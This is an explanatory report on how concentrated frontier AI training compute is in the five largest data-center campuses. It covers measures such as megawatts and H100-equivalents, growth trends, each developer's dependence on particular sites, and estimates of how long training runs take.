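# Concentration of frontier AI training compute in a handful of campuses

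## What is a frontier training campus and how is its size measured?

A frontier training campus is a group of data-center buildings, close together and under one owner or operator, with enough specialized chips to develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Five companies lead that work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Sites of this size are new. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems with more than 10,000 AI chips were rare in 2019, and that by 2024 companies were running some more than ten times as large. At the end of November 2026, the largest campus, in Memphis, Tennessee, could draw about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) for its computers alone. The next four largest are also in the United States.

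Because so few frontier training campuses exist, people who work on AI policy have begun to ask what would happen if one failed or was attacked, and whether a government could oversee AI development by watching them. The answers depend on what happens at a campus and on its actual size.

### Chips, clusters and three kinds of work

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and making or running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding. AI chips do many of these operations at once. The most common AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google also designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium.

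"Compute" can mean how fast chips can do arithmetic, in operations per second, or the total number of operations a job takes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from SpaceXAI's predecessor xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The campus that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. At that peak, it would perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took in roughly three days, though real training runs fall well short of peak.

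A cluster is a set of chips joined by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Builders pack the chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts (kW), about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Air cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and carries the heat to cooling equipment outdoors.

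Training creates or improves a model. The chips process huge amounts of text, images or practice tasks and adjust the model's numbers a little at each step. Around any large training run, researchers also carry out many experiments, which are smaller computations to find out which design, data or method works best. Inference means running a finished model, either to answer users or to generate data for further training.

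A single campus may be used to run experiments, train models and serve users at the same time. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, counts a site as an AI data center whichever of these its owner does there. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) that contain AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings need not share a network, and Epoch AI uses "data center" for both a lone building and a campus.

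Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes Meta's Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, as a mix of weatherproof tents, rented halls and conventional buildings along the full length of a business park. The campus counts as one site, but that alone does not make it one cluster. An operator can also divide a campus among several customers or run many jobs side by side. A company can also link several campuses into one cluster, though Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says it has so far been demonstrated only below frontier scale. The size of a campus is therefore the most that one training run could use there, and the actual run may be much smaller.

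### Measuring in megawatts

The usual measure of a campus is electrical. IT power is the peak power that its computing equipment can draw, which includes the AI chips and also the ordinary processors, memory and network gear around them. Cooling and other overhead come on top, and the sum is total facility power. The two are linked in Epoch AI's *Methodology* by a simple product:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

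Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Without better evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the few companies that own most large cloud data centers, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. Each of the eight buildings at Abilene has about 103 megawatts (MW) of IT power and 147 MW of total facility power. The whole campus therefore has 824 MW of IT power and nearly 1,200 MW of total facility power, so press reports of a "1.2-gigawatt" Abilene are consistent with a table that lists it at 824 MW.

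Both numbers describe capacity. Average consumption at the sites Epoch AI tracks is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site drawing one gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million US homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

### From megawatts to chips to H100-equivalents

Power is a rough guide to computing capacity, because some chips do far more arithmetic per watt than others. Counting chips is no better, because capacity per chip also varies. At Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips had the same capacity as about 300,000 Nvidia H100s.

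The H100, a chip from 2022, has become the common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a coarse, fast format that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that figure because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Epoch AI halves the number because training runs rarely use sparsity. The unit measures only peak arithmetic speed, so two clusters with the same H100e can differ in memory or network speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit and similarly warns against relying on operations per second alone.

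Two formulas connect the measures:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

Server power per chip is a server's total power divided by the number of chips in it. The factor of 1.14 accounts for the computing equipment outside the AI servers.

For example, SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing describes the first cluster at Colossus 2, the large Memphis campus, as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean server power, which works out to 1.91 kW per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 2.18 kW of IT power per chip, or 239 MW for the cluster. Each chip performs about 5 × 10^15 operations per second, as many as 2.53 H100s, so the cluster's capacity is 278,000 H100e.

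Outsiders don't know how many chips most campuses have, so they have to start the calculation from megawatts. At 2.18 kW per chip, one 103 MW building at Abilene can power about 47,000 chips of the same type. At 2.53 H100e each, that is about 120,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 127,000, so a ratio taken from another company's site produces an estimate within about 6 percent of that figure. The estimate is this close only because both sites use the same generation of Nvidia chips.

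Epoch AI also estimates capital cost from power, using a rate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, the first Colossus 2 cluster cost about $9.1 billion. Epoch AI applies the same rate to every site, regardless of its chips or opening date, on the grounds that the price of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat. A campus's cost estimate is therefore its power estimate multiplied by a fixed rate, and it would not reflect any discount the owner got on chips.

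### The five largest campuses

At the end of November 2026, the same five sites led Epoch AI's rankings by power and by computing capacity. The last column below shows the ratio of the two measures.

| Campus | Chip owner | User | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
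| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity because it uses Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that it has no other kind. The gap between power and computing capacity can be much wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power but only 81,000 H100e. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, two-fifths of the ratio at Colossus 2.

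The owner and the user of a campus are often different companies. Only Prometheus has a single company as both its owner and its only user. OpenAI and Anthropic own none of the chips at the five campuses, but between them they use, or probably use, four of the sites. Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site in Memphis, under a May 2026 agreement, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Cursor, the other outside company listed at Colossus 2, makes AI coding tools. Ownership and use can therefore be concentrated in different companies, and neither determines how many sites the chips are spread across.

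These figures change quickly, and some depend on guesses about dates. Earlier in November, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e, which put New Carlisle first by power, and both sets of numbers are still in circulation. The Prometheus figure is based on the assumption that two gas-fired power plants were fully in service by November 30, as planning documents suggested. In late August, infrared drone video supported only 471 MW. At Abilene, Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and the date for the last two is an estimate. Epoch AI expects its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The list of five is probably right, but Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are only a thousand H100e apart, too close to rank reliably.

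### How fast the record has grown

Colossus 1 reached about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024, with 139 MW of IT power. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site then rose to 200,000 at Colossus 1 in February 2025, 300,000 at New Carlisle in June, 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta in October, 690,000 at New Carlisle in March 2026 and 1.1 million at Colossus 2 that summer. A line fitted to the observations up to May 2026 shows that the record grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, doubling every seven months.

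That fit uses ten data points, each of them an estimate. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates within their likely errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The series, from June 2026, had Prometheus taking the record in February and again in May, but the newer page on that campus puts it at 419,000 H100e in both months, below New Carlisle. Even with that correction, the rise from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1,475,000 in November 2026 is a doubling about every seven months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months in the preceding years, with the number of chips and the performance of each chip both growing about 1.6 times a year.

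The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, or growing about 2.3 times a year, according to a September 2026 finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips account for the difference. If computing capacity grows 3.3 times a year while power grows 2.3 times, computing capacity per megawatt must grow about 1.4 times. This matches Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year.

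The improvement is uneven, however. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt when it set its record. The first cluster at Colossus 2, built with the next generation of chips, had about 1,160 in October 2025. The campus as a whole had barely more than that at the end of November 2026, so its fivefold growth in between came almost entirely from more power.

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no campus to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the trend around the turn of 2028, as Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana and a campus at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, neared completion. On October 30, it cut its forecast for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to about 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity,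 2026* projects that it will have 2,263 MW in 2028, nearly twice Colossus 2's current capacity.

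## How much of the world's AI compute do the largest campuses hold?

The five largest campuses hold roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute, measured as the capacity of installed AI chips. At the end of 2025, the largest campuses of the time held between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the compute that the five frontier developers used. Individual developers can depend much more heavily on one or two campuses. One campus in Indiana had about 40 percent of Anthropic's compute, and two in Memphis had nearly all of SpaceXAI's. All these figures include experiments and inference as well as training, because nobody outside the companies knows the figures for training alone.

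### All the AI compute in the world

At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's site-by-site estimates, New Carlisle had about 470,000 H100e, Fairwater Atlanta 370,000, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 about 280,000 each, and Abilene 250,000, for a total of 1.65 million. Prometheus may also belong in the top five, because it grew from 92,000 H100e in mid-October to 410,000 by January 18. If all 410,000 were already running at New Year, Prometheus replaces Abilene and the total rises to 1.81 million. About 1.7 million is a reasonable middle estimate.

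The world total is harder to estimate because the best data are on sales, and chips start operating some time after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Chipmakers record a sale on delivery, often to a company that still has to build the chips into servers before they can be installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. If the typical delay between sale and operation was one quarter, about 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025; if it was two quarters, about 12 million were.

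If 16 million chips were operating, the five largest sites held between 10 and 11 percent of the world's AI compute. Their share rises to 14 percent if we assume the longer delay between sale and operation, and falls to under 9 percent if we count every chip sold.

Epoch AI has published no matching world total for late 2026, but its site data offer another route. On November 30, the 99 sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* had a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, of which the five largest had 4,419 MW. Epoch AI also estimates that on December 3 its database covered 46 percent of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Multiplying the two shares gives:

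Share of tracked power: 4,419 MW ÷ 15,700 MW = 28 percent

Share of world compute: 28 percent × 46 percent = 13 percent

The weak step in this estimate is using power in place of computing capacity, because sites differ in how much computing they get from each megawatt. The top five average about 1,100 H100 equivalents (H100e) per megawatt. Among smaller sites, Epoch AI's figures give about 1,400 for Lake Mariner, which is filled with Google's newest TPUs, and fewer than 500 for Huawei's site at Wuhu. The top five's true share is above 13 percent if the other 94 sites average less computing per megawatt than the top five, and below 13 percent if they average more.

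The coverage estimate is a bigger source of error. Its 90 percent interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the five campuses could hold from 8 to 22 percent of world compute. The upper end looks unlikely, because it would be right only if Epoch AI had badly underestimated the compute at the sites it tracks. At 1,100 H100e per megawatt, the 99 sites would hold about 17 million H100e. If that were 79 percent of the world total, the total would be less than 22 million, hardly more than chipmakers had already sold a year earlier.

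A rough check that doesn't use the coverage estimate gives a similar answer. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow two- to threefold in 2026. At those rates, a stock of 16 million H100e would grow to between 30 and 44 million in eleven months. The five largest campuses by computing capacity had 4.85 million H100e, or 11 to 16 percent of that total.

It is unclear whether the largest campuses' share of the world's AI compute has risen. The estimated share went from 10 or 11 percent to 13 percent in eleven months, but the errors on both numbers are larger than the difference between them. The combined capacity of the top five campuses nearly tripled over that period, while the world's stock may have grown almost as fast.

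### The compute that frontier developers use

A lot of AI compute goes to work other than frontier models. Companies use it to rank posts and advertisements, run models that anyone can download, generate images, and work on biology and robotics. Readers interested in frontier AI may want to exclude these uses and compare the campuses' compute only with what frontier developers use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this for the end of 2025, counting research, training and inference together:

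| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A rival's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
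| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company chip counts at two campuses |

The middle estimates sum to 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million then operating. The total slightly overstates the compute in use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts all the chips available to a developer, including any that are idle.

The evidence behind the five rows varies widely in quality. OpenAI is the only developer to have published its capacity over time: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts gigawatts into chips by assuming that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling. It also allows a 10 percent chance that the gigawatts include cooling and other overhead, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and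 going rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate.

Epoch AI had to rely on an OpenAI memo to investors for Anthropic's capacity, which the memo put at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips made by Amazon and Google. OpenAI also competes with Anthropic, so its memo is not neutral evidence.

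The Google and Meta rows contain the most guesswork. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks about 3.42 million were running. Google's finance chief has disclosed that about half the company's AI compute goes to Google Cloud, its business of renting out computers and software. DeepMind uses some of the cloud half, because that is where business customers run its Gemini models, and some of the internal half. Epoch AI combines them like this:

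DeepMind's compute = operating chips × (cloud share × DeepMind's part of the cloud share + internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal share)

3.42 million × (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57) = about 1.57 million H100e

Only the two 0.50s come from Google. The 0.35 and the 0.57 are Epoch AI's judgment, and it considers anything from about a third to two-thirds plausible for DeepMind's overall share of Google's operating chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, nearly as much as OpenAI's whole research and development budget, which indirectly supports a large share. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepMind's training at roughly 40 percent of Google's compute, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with the even split Google disclosed. Google's search, advertising, maps and self-driving cars also need AI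 chips, which suggests a smaller share for DeepMind.

Meta does not disclose how it divides its compute between its frontier lab and the recommender systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. SemiAnalysis attributed about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the lab, and some analysts said on a podcast that recommenders took 50 to 60 percent of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI's central estimate for the lab is just over half, with a range of 33 to 80 percent that it calls "vibe-sy". Frontier work is not clearly separate from other work at either company, so even full access to both companies' records might not produce one correct number.

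The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI neither pays for nor controls. Epoch AI leaves these chips out, and including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. Amazon and Google also serve Anthropic's models to their customers, but Anthropic pays for those chips, so Epoch AI includes them in Anthropic's total.

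### What belongs in the numerator

The five largest sites held 1.65 million H100e, equal to 27 percent of the 6.1 million that frontier developers used. That percentage is an upper estimate of the share of their compute at these sites, since they may not have been using every chip there. At the end of 2025, the uncertainty was about Fairwater Atlanta, because any split of that site between OpenAI and Microsoft is secret. If Microsoft had the whole site, the frontier developers used 1.27 million H100e at the top five, or 21 percent of their total.

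Uncertainty in the denominator widens the range. The share could be as low as 15 percent if every developer is at the top of its interval, and as high as 39 percent if every developer is at the bottom. The five estimates are unlikely to all be wrong by that much in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent, since the Google and Meta figures both depend on assumptions about how many chips Nvidia sold to each company and how long installation took.

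The numerator has become harder to work out since then. Anthropic rents an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. SpaceX has also agreed to rent Google 110,000 GPUs, probably about 280,000 H100e, from October 2026, and has a smaller deal with Reflection AI, a startup that develops models. Chips that DeepMind or Anthropic uses at Colossus 2 still count as frontier compute, though no longer as SpaceXAI's. Chips that Google rents for its cloud customers might not count as frontier compute. Prometheus is also hard to count, because Meta could use the campus for its recommenders as well as its lab.

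For late 2026, it is possible to give only a rough upper limit on the five largest campuses' share. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold during the year. If the five developers' combined compute grew three- to fourfold, it would reach 18 to 25 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, and the five largest campuses could supply at most 20 to 26 percent of that total.

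The gap between the frontier developers' compute and the world total may also close. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which they start from 20 percent and their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share would then reach 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent within five, and the choice between dividing by the world's compute and by the frontier developers' would matter much less. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last, because AI companies and their suppliers were already on course to spend close to $1 trillion a year in 2026.

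### How much one developer depends on one site

An outage at a campus affects the companies that use it, so what matters to each company is the share of its own compute located there. The table below shows these shares at the end of 2025. Except for Prometheus, the ranges come from uncertainty in each developer's total compute.

| Developer | Campus | Campus capacity (H100e) | Share of developer's compute |
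|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 40% (27–56%) |
| OpenAI | Abilene | 250,000 | 14% (11–20%) |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 | 276,000 | about 44% |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 278,000 | about 45% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Prometheus | 92,000–410,000 | 9–41% at most |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany | 210,000 | 13% at most (8–21%) |

Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user. Anthropic probably also used an Amazon campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100 equivalents. If Anthropic had both campuses to itself, they held 56 percent of its compute.

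OpenAI depended less on Abilene, where only two of eight buildings were operating at that point. It may have relied more on Fairwater Atlanta, which would have supplied 21 percent of its compute if OpenAI had used the whole site.

SpaceXAI is the most concentrated case, with close to nine-tenths of its compute in or near one city. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had 554,000 H100e, and Epoch AI assumes that the company used all of it. Epoch AI estimates the company's total at 615,000 or 635,000 H100e. The higher estimate allows a one-in-three chance that some of Colossus 2's second batch of chips was already running. The rest of the company's compute was at smaller sites and in rented cloud capacity, which Epoch AI could only estimate at between 30,000 and 120,000 H100e.

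The upper limits for Meta and DeepMind assume that each lab had its whole campus to itself. DeepMind's limit is still modest, since New Albany was the largest Google site in Epoch AI's data at the time.

These shares have shifted in 2026. Besides its space at the two Colossus campuses, Anthropic now has chips at Lake Mariner and has added CoreWeave as a supplier. Some outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year. If those forecasts are for IT power, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would be 17 to 21 percent of Anthropic's capacity, down from over 40 percent by the same measure a year before. Abilene's 824 MW would be 14 to 16 percent of OpenAI's, barely changed from a year before, even though the campus now has about four times as many H100e. SpaceXAI's compute has become more concentrated because it rented out Colossus 1, and most of what remains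 is at Colossus 2.

### Few owners, many sites

Ownership of AI chips is much more concentrated than their location. Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newsletter gives looser figures for the same dataset, "about two-thirds", up from about 60 percent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. The estimate for Google's TPUs alone ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents, a spread equal to seven percent of all AI compute sold.

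Google owns the most AI compute, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Meta owns a little over 10 percent, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together own roughly a third.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips as owned by the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data center. Chips that OpenAI rents from Oracle count as Oracle's. Epoch AI (2026) assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon, which was reasonable for 2025 but will need correcting once Anthropic receives the TPUs it plans to buy. The figures cover chips sold, including those not yet installed.

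At the end of 2025, the five largest owners had about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, while the five largest sites had about 10 percent. The shares differ so much because an owner can spread its chips over many sites, as Google does. Epoch AI's June data list eleven Google sites, from Oregon to Ohio, that were operating at the end of 2025. New Albany was the largest, and most of the others had fewer than 100,000 H100e. Together the eleven had about 940,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of what Google was running. Google has since built up larger sites. Its campus at Pryor, Oklahoma, reached 637,000 H100e and was fifth in the world by computing capacity earlier in November 2026, before Prometheus passed it. Google now has no campus in the top five, although it has more AI compute than any other company.

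The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks hold an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute. Excluding the five largest, they average about 120 MW of IT power, a tenth of Colossus 2's. If the untracked 54 percent has similar compute per megawatt, it uses about 18 GW of capacity. If all of that capacity were at sites below 100 MW, there would have to be more than 180 of them. The actual number of untracked sites could be lower, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and some of those are large.

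Epoch AI's coverage of the world's AI compute has risen quickly, but this doesn't by itself show that compute has become more concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of world capacity in March 2025. In November of that year, the 13 large US sites that Epoch AI tracked had the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100 chips, or about 15 percent of all chips delivered. By September 2026, Epoch AI's coverage had reached 44 percent, across 86 sites. Part of that increase came from construction, but much of it came from researchers finding sites that already existed.

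A rule binding five companies would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips, while a rule binding the operators of the five largest sites would cover about an eighth. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, and a cloud company that rents out a building full of chips may know little about what its customer does with them.

China's share is small by either measure. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e, which is less than any of the leading US hyperscalers owned. This figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with wide uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Those chips would add roughly a tenth to China's total, a significant amount for China, but would barely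 change the global distribution of compute.

Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei may hold about as large a share of Chinese companies' AI compute as the top five campuses hold of the world's. It had 66,000 H100e in late December 2025 and 130,000 by early January, or between 6 and 13 percent of what Chinese companies owned. Epoch AI covers mostly American sites, so it may have missed larger Chinese ones.

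### Why nobody can give the share of training compute

All of these estimates are based on chips, megawatts or money, none of which show how the chips were used. A company can use the same chips to train a model one month and to serve users the next. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, let alone how they divide them between kinds of work.

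The little that is known about this division allows only wide ranges. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, so around 900,000 H100e went to research and development at the end of the year. Abilene's 250,000 H100e could have supplied as much as 28 percent of that, or none if OpenAI used the campus only to run ChatGPT. The range for Anthropic is even wider. Research and training took most of its compute spending in 2025. If they used just over half of its chips, about 600,000 H100e, New Carlisle could have supplied between none and almost four-fifths of that.

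Even these figures overstate how much compute goes to training. Epoch AI earlier found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of released models. A campus could therefore be essential to a company's research without having trained any of its products, or the reverse.

To calculate the share, one would need each developer to report its chip-hours at every site over some period, such as a quarter, separated by type of chip and type of work. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, and weighting it by the chip's H100e makes different chips comparable. The calculation would then be simple:

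Training share of the largest sites = weighted training chip-hours at those sites ÷ weighted training chip-hours at all sites

Agreeing on what counts as training would be the difficult part. Developers now use large amounts of inference to generate training data. A company that counts this work as inference would report much less training than a company that counts the same work as training. The reports would need at least four categories: final training runs, experiments, generating training data, and serving users. Someone would also have to check the reports against the operators' records.

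Smaller disclosures would still help. If Google and Meta stated how much of their compute goes to their frontier labs, estimates of the developers' total would no longer rely on their largest guesses. If the other developers published yearly power figures, as OpenAI has, outsiders could track changes in each company's dependence on its main campus. And if companies reported how many chips their largest training run used, outsiders could tell how much of a campus such a run occupies. Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but it used only 32,000 to train Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025.

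## Does a frontier model have to be trained at one of the largest campuses?

Developers did not need one of the largest campuses to train the frontier models of 2025 and 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations, more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, takes about 20 days on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 GPUs. Dozens of sites could finish it within three months. Companies still want bigger campuses, partly because final training runs use only a small part of their compute and partly because future runs may be much larger.

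### How long a run takes

The length of a run depends on its total operations and on how fast the chips work:

Time in seconds = total operations ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10^15 × utilization)

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into the arithmetic of training. It stays well below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of how AI might develop, assumes 40 percent. At 30 percent, a run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 H100e works out as:

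10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.30) = 1.68 million seconds, or 19.5 days

The time falls in proportion as the number of chips rises:

| Capacity (H100e) | A site of about that size | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,475,000 | Colossus 2, end of November 2026 | 1.3 days |
| 1,100,000 | Colossus 2, earlier that month | 1.8 days |
| 127,000 | One of the eight buildings at Abilene | 15 days |
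| 100,000 | Colossus 1, September 2024 | 20 days |
| 50,000 | Google's site at Red Oak, Texas, early 2026 | 39 days |
| 21,700 | Lake Mariner, late 2025 | 90 days |

A developer that can spend three months on training therefore needs about 21,700 H100e. That is about 8,600 chips of the type in Colossus 2's first cluster, with an IT power of 19 MW.

In Epoch AI's June 2026 list, 37 sites had at least that much by the end of May, including sites in China, Malaysia, Indonesia and Portugal. Another nine were due to reach it by early December, for a total of 46. At least one of the nine seems to have been delayed. The Cedar Rapids campus was supposed to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November, which would have put it among the five largest at the end of that month. But Epoch AI now tracks 99 sites, many more than in June, so the true number is probably higher than 46.

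The calculation assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout. Most current chips do 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, so a 16-bit run would take twice as long. Finishing it in 90 days would require 43,300 H100e, and only two of the 37 sites are too small for that.

Lower utilization makes more difference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips spend much of their time generating the attempts, which uses them less efficiently. Denain and Wu put utilization for this kind of training at 5 to 20 percent in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another. A run that averaged 10 percent overall would need 65,000 H100e to finish in 90 days, and about 28 of the sites had that many.

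The formula also assumes that the operator gives the whole site to one job and has a network that can support it. Developers can't shorten a run indefinitely by adding chips. Each training step splits a batch of data across the chips, and beyond a certain batch size, adding more data to each step improves the model little. The 1.3 days for Colossus 2 is therefore a theoretical minimum, and a real run there would probably take much longer. The estimates for the smaller sites are more realistic.

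### How large actual runs have been

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that links to a clarification on Twitter. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

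Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Commenter Vladimir Nesov responded to this in a reply to backslashN, halving a guess for the Claude Opus 4 models from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000. Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows for larger runs among Anthropic's strongest models, and suggested 3 × 10^26 16-bit operations for Claude Fable 5.0.

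There is better evidence about the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, than about the number of operations used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. Its estimate of the cluster size is based partly on satellite images of Microsoft's site at Goodyear, Arizona. Goodyear has since grown to about 210,000 H100e, a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity.

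Multiplying chips by days gives 3.6 to 16.5 million H100-days for GPT-4.5. At 30 percent utilization, that is 1.8 × 10^26 to 8.5 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 16-bit.

The table below applies the formula to these runs and to Grok 4, again at 30 percent utilization. Epoch AI has little data on closed frontier models released after early 2025, so the last two rows rely on Nesov's guesses.

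| Run | Size | H100e needed to finish in 90 days | Days on Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most 2026 Claude models | Under 10^26 operations | Under 21,700 (43,300 if 16-bit) | Under 1.3 (2.6 if 16-bit) |
| GPT-4.5 | 3.6–16.5 million H100-days | 40,000–183,000 | 2.4–11 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 operations, assumed 8-bit | 108,000 | 6.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (guess) | 3 × 10^26 operations, 16-bit | 130,000 | 7.9 |
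| Anthropic's next larger run (guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 operations, 16-bit | 650,000 | 40 |

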